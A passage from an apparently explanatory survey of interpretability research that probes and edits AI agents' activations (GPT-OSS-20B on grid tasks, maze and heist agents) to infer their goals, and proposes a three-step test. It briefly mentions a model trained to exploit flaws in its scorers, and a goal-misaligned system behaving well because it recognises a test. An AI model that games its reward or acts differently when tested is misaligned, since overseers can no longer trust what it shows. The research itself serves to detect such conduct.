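| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
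| Distance to the goal | 3.2 steps off on average | 2.7 steps off on average |

Guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning did slightly better than those from after it. The probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and all of the first seven in 3.8%. Blind guessing would get about one five-move plan in a thousand right, but it is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. The study lacks the comparison with the raw input that makes other probing results convincing. The model's activations therefore show roughly where the goal is and often which way the model will go next, but little of the rest of the route.

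Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's mistakes make sense given its own picture of the grid, which they decoded with a probe. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal. The evidence is only moderately strong, because overall the moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. Many moves that looked wrong on the decoded grid were right on the real one, so the probe's errors account for part of the mismatch between the moves and the decoded grid.

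They then tried to change the goal by activation patching, using pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer always changed it, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing the description of the grid in every layer is close to rewriting the prompt, so this does not locate a goal inside the model. By contrast, changing a single activation was often enough to redirect the maze agent.

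### The belief–action gap

A later study, with several of the same researchers, asks how well a model's choices follow from what its activations contain. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the same model on a fixed 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. As an estimate of the model's *beliefs*, they took the probabilities that probes gave to each possible state of the game. They estimated its *values* by inverse reinforcement learning, giving each state a score *g* that a linear formula computes from the model's activations. They fitted the formula so that

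probability of a move = e^*g*(state after the move) / (sum of e^*g*(state after each of the four moves))

matched the moves that the model made. The *belief–action gap* is then

best average *g* of any single move − average *g* of the move the model made

with both averages taken over the decoded beliefs. In an example they constructed, going up has an average score of 3.95, but the agent goes right, which has 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. A gap of zero would mean that the move is the best one given the estimated beliefs and values.

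Before reasoning, the probes identified whether the agent held the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy in states they had not been trained on. After reasoning, accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key and 88.6% for the door. Accuracy for the agent's exact position also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. Yet the average gap narrowed from 0.467 to 0.268. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings the model's actions closer to its beliefs and preferences without making its representation of the grid more accurate.

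The gap may have shrunk partly because of how the researchers measured it. When the decoded beliefs spread over many states, the average scores of the four moves tend to become more alike, which shrinks the gap whatever the model does. They also fitted separate value formulas before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not on quite the same scale.

The value estimates are more informative about goals, mainly because they were so poor. The formula predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, where guessing would give about 25%. In a separate experiment on a grid with four rooms, the researchers kept the activations and the fitting procedure but replaced the model's own moves with the optimal ones. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. Some of this rise is unsurprising, because the model's moves, unlike the optimal ones, include random variation. Still, researchers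 can extract nearly perfect values for solving the grid from a model that often acts otherwise. Those values reflect what the formula was trained to find, so they are not evidence that the model has the corresponding goal. Okcu and colleagues warn that even the values fitted to the model's own moves may not be its true ones.

The model can also have the relevant information and fail to act on it. In three decisions it walked into a wall, although it correctly said the way was blocked when asked separately about the same grid. Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preferred move through its reasoning and found 682 changes. Only 14 of these coincided with any of its answers to six factual questions about the grid becoming right or wrong. As far as these questions can show, then, the model usually does not change its plan because it has corrected a belief.

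Okcu and colleagues' editing experiments gave results similar to Arghal and colleagues'. When they pushed the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens in the direction associated with a chosen move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. Replacing the whole activations at one layer with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Changing the written reasoning was much more effective. When they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of about 60 to 67%, and the move it had originally made 13 to 17%. For this model, a test that edits only activations at the end of the reasoning would miss much of what controls the next move.

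### An aim that the researchers chose

Nobody knows what GPT-OSS-20B ultimately pursues, if anything, so researchers cannot check whether a goal they infer for it is correct. They can check when they choose the objective themselves, and Amin and Singh's simulated agents are a simple case. The estimated rewards came close to the true ones, though the estimates used only the agents' behaviour.

One language model was trained to exploit flaws in scoring systems, and its activations contained "reward" and "bias" even when the question was about arithmetic. These words do not show whether the model adds chocolate to recipes because it expects a higher score or because training made this a habit. To find out, researchers could convince the model that the scorers no longer favour chocolate. The model should stop adding it if the aim was a higher score, and continue if it was a habit. Researchers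 could then remove the directions for "reward" from the activations and see whether the same behaviours change.

### A test in three steps

These studies suggest a way to test whether a decoded step, such as fetching a key, is a means to a supposed goal, such as reaching an exit.

1. *Break the link.* Change the situation so that the step no longer helps, for example by removing the door, and make sure that the agent can tell. An agent that used the key only to reach the exit should now ignore it.
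2. *Remove the end.* Take away the exit but leave the key and the door. If the agent still fetches the key, the exit is not the only reason it does so.
3. *Edit the supposed goal.* Change the internal representation of the exit and leave the key and the grid alone. If the key was a means, the plan should re-form around the new goal, with whatever steps that goal requires. If the agent values the key for itself, it should still fetch it.

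If an agent passes up the key in steps 1 and 2, that is clear evidence that the key was only a step towards its goal. An agent that still fetches the key may value it for its own sake, be following a habit or have misunderstood the change. Varying the length of the detour helps to separate value from habit, and asking the agent about the grid or probing for its beliefs helps to rule out a misunderstanding.

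Step 3 matters because behaviour can mislead. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when that is useful to it. For example, it might leave the key alone during a test because it has recognised the test. Editing the goal itself does not depend on what the system chooses to show, provided that researchers have found the right representation.

| Step | System | What researchers did | Result |
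|---|---|---|---|
| Break the link | Maze agent | Moved the cheese away from the corner | Agents trained with the cheese always in the corner went to the corner |
| Break the link | Heist agent | Removed the locks | Took the blue key first 93% of the time |
| Break the link | GPT-OSS-20B | Removed the door | Picked up the key in 17% of runs |
| Remove the end | Maze agent | Removed the cheese | Turned towards the corner with 96% probability in one maze |
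| Edit the goal | Maze agent | Changed one activation | Often went to the new place |
| Edit the goal | GPT-OSS-20B | Copied activations from a grid with the agent or goal moved | No effect in one layer, always worked in all layers |

Researchers have applied all three steps to maze agents, though in separate studies and not always on the same network. The results suggest that the corner had become a target in its own right. Neither study of GPT-OSS-20B removed the exit or isolated a goal with its edits, so the procedure remains incomplete for language models.

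Even in the maze agent, editing the target doesn't test whether the agent plans new intermediate steps. Changing channel 55 moves the place where the agent expects its target, but the agent needs nothing else to get there. When researchers wrote the beginning of a route into the Sokoban agent, it filled in the rest. This shows that a plan can re-form around an edit, but the destination stayed the same. A stricter test would give the agent a new goal that requires new intermediate steps. Heist suits this test because the agent must fetch keys to reach the gem, and researchers can already change its target by adding a constant to a layer. If they made the gem its target in a maze with locks, a plan that re-formed properly would include the keys to those locks and no others.
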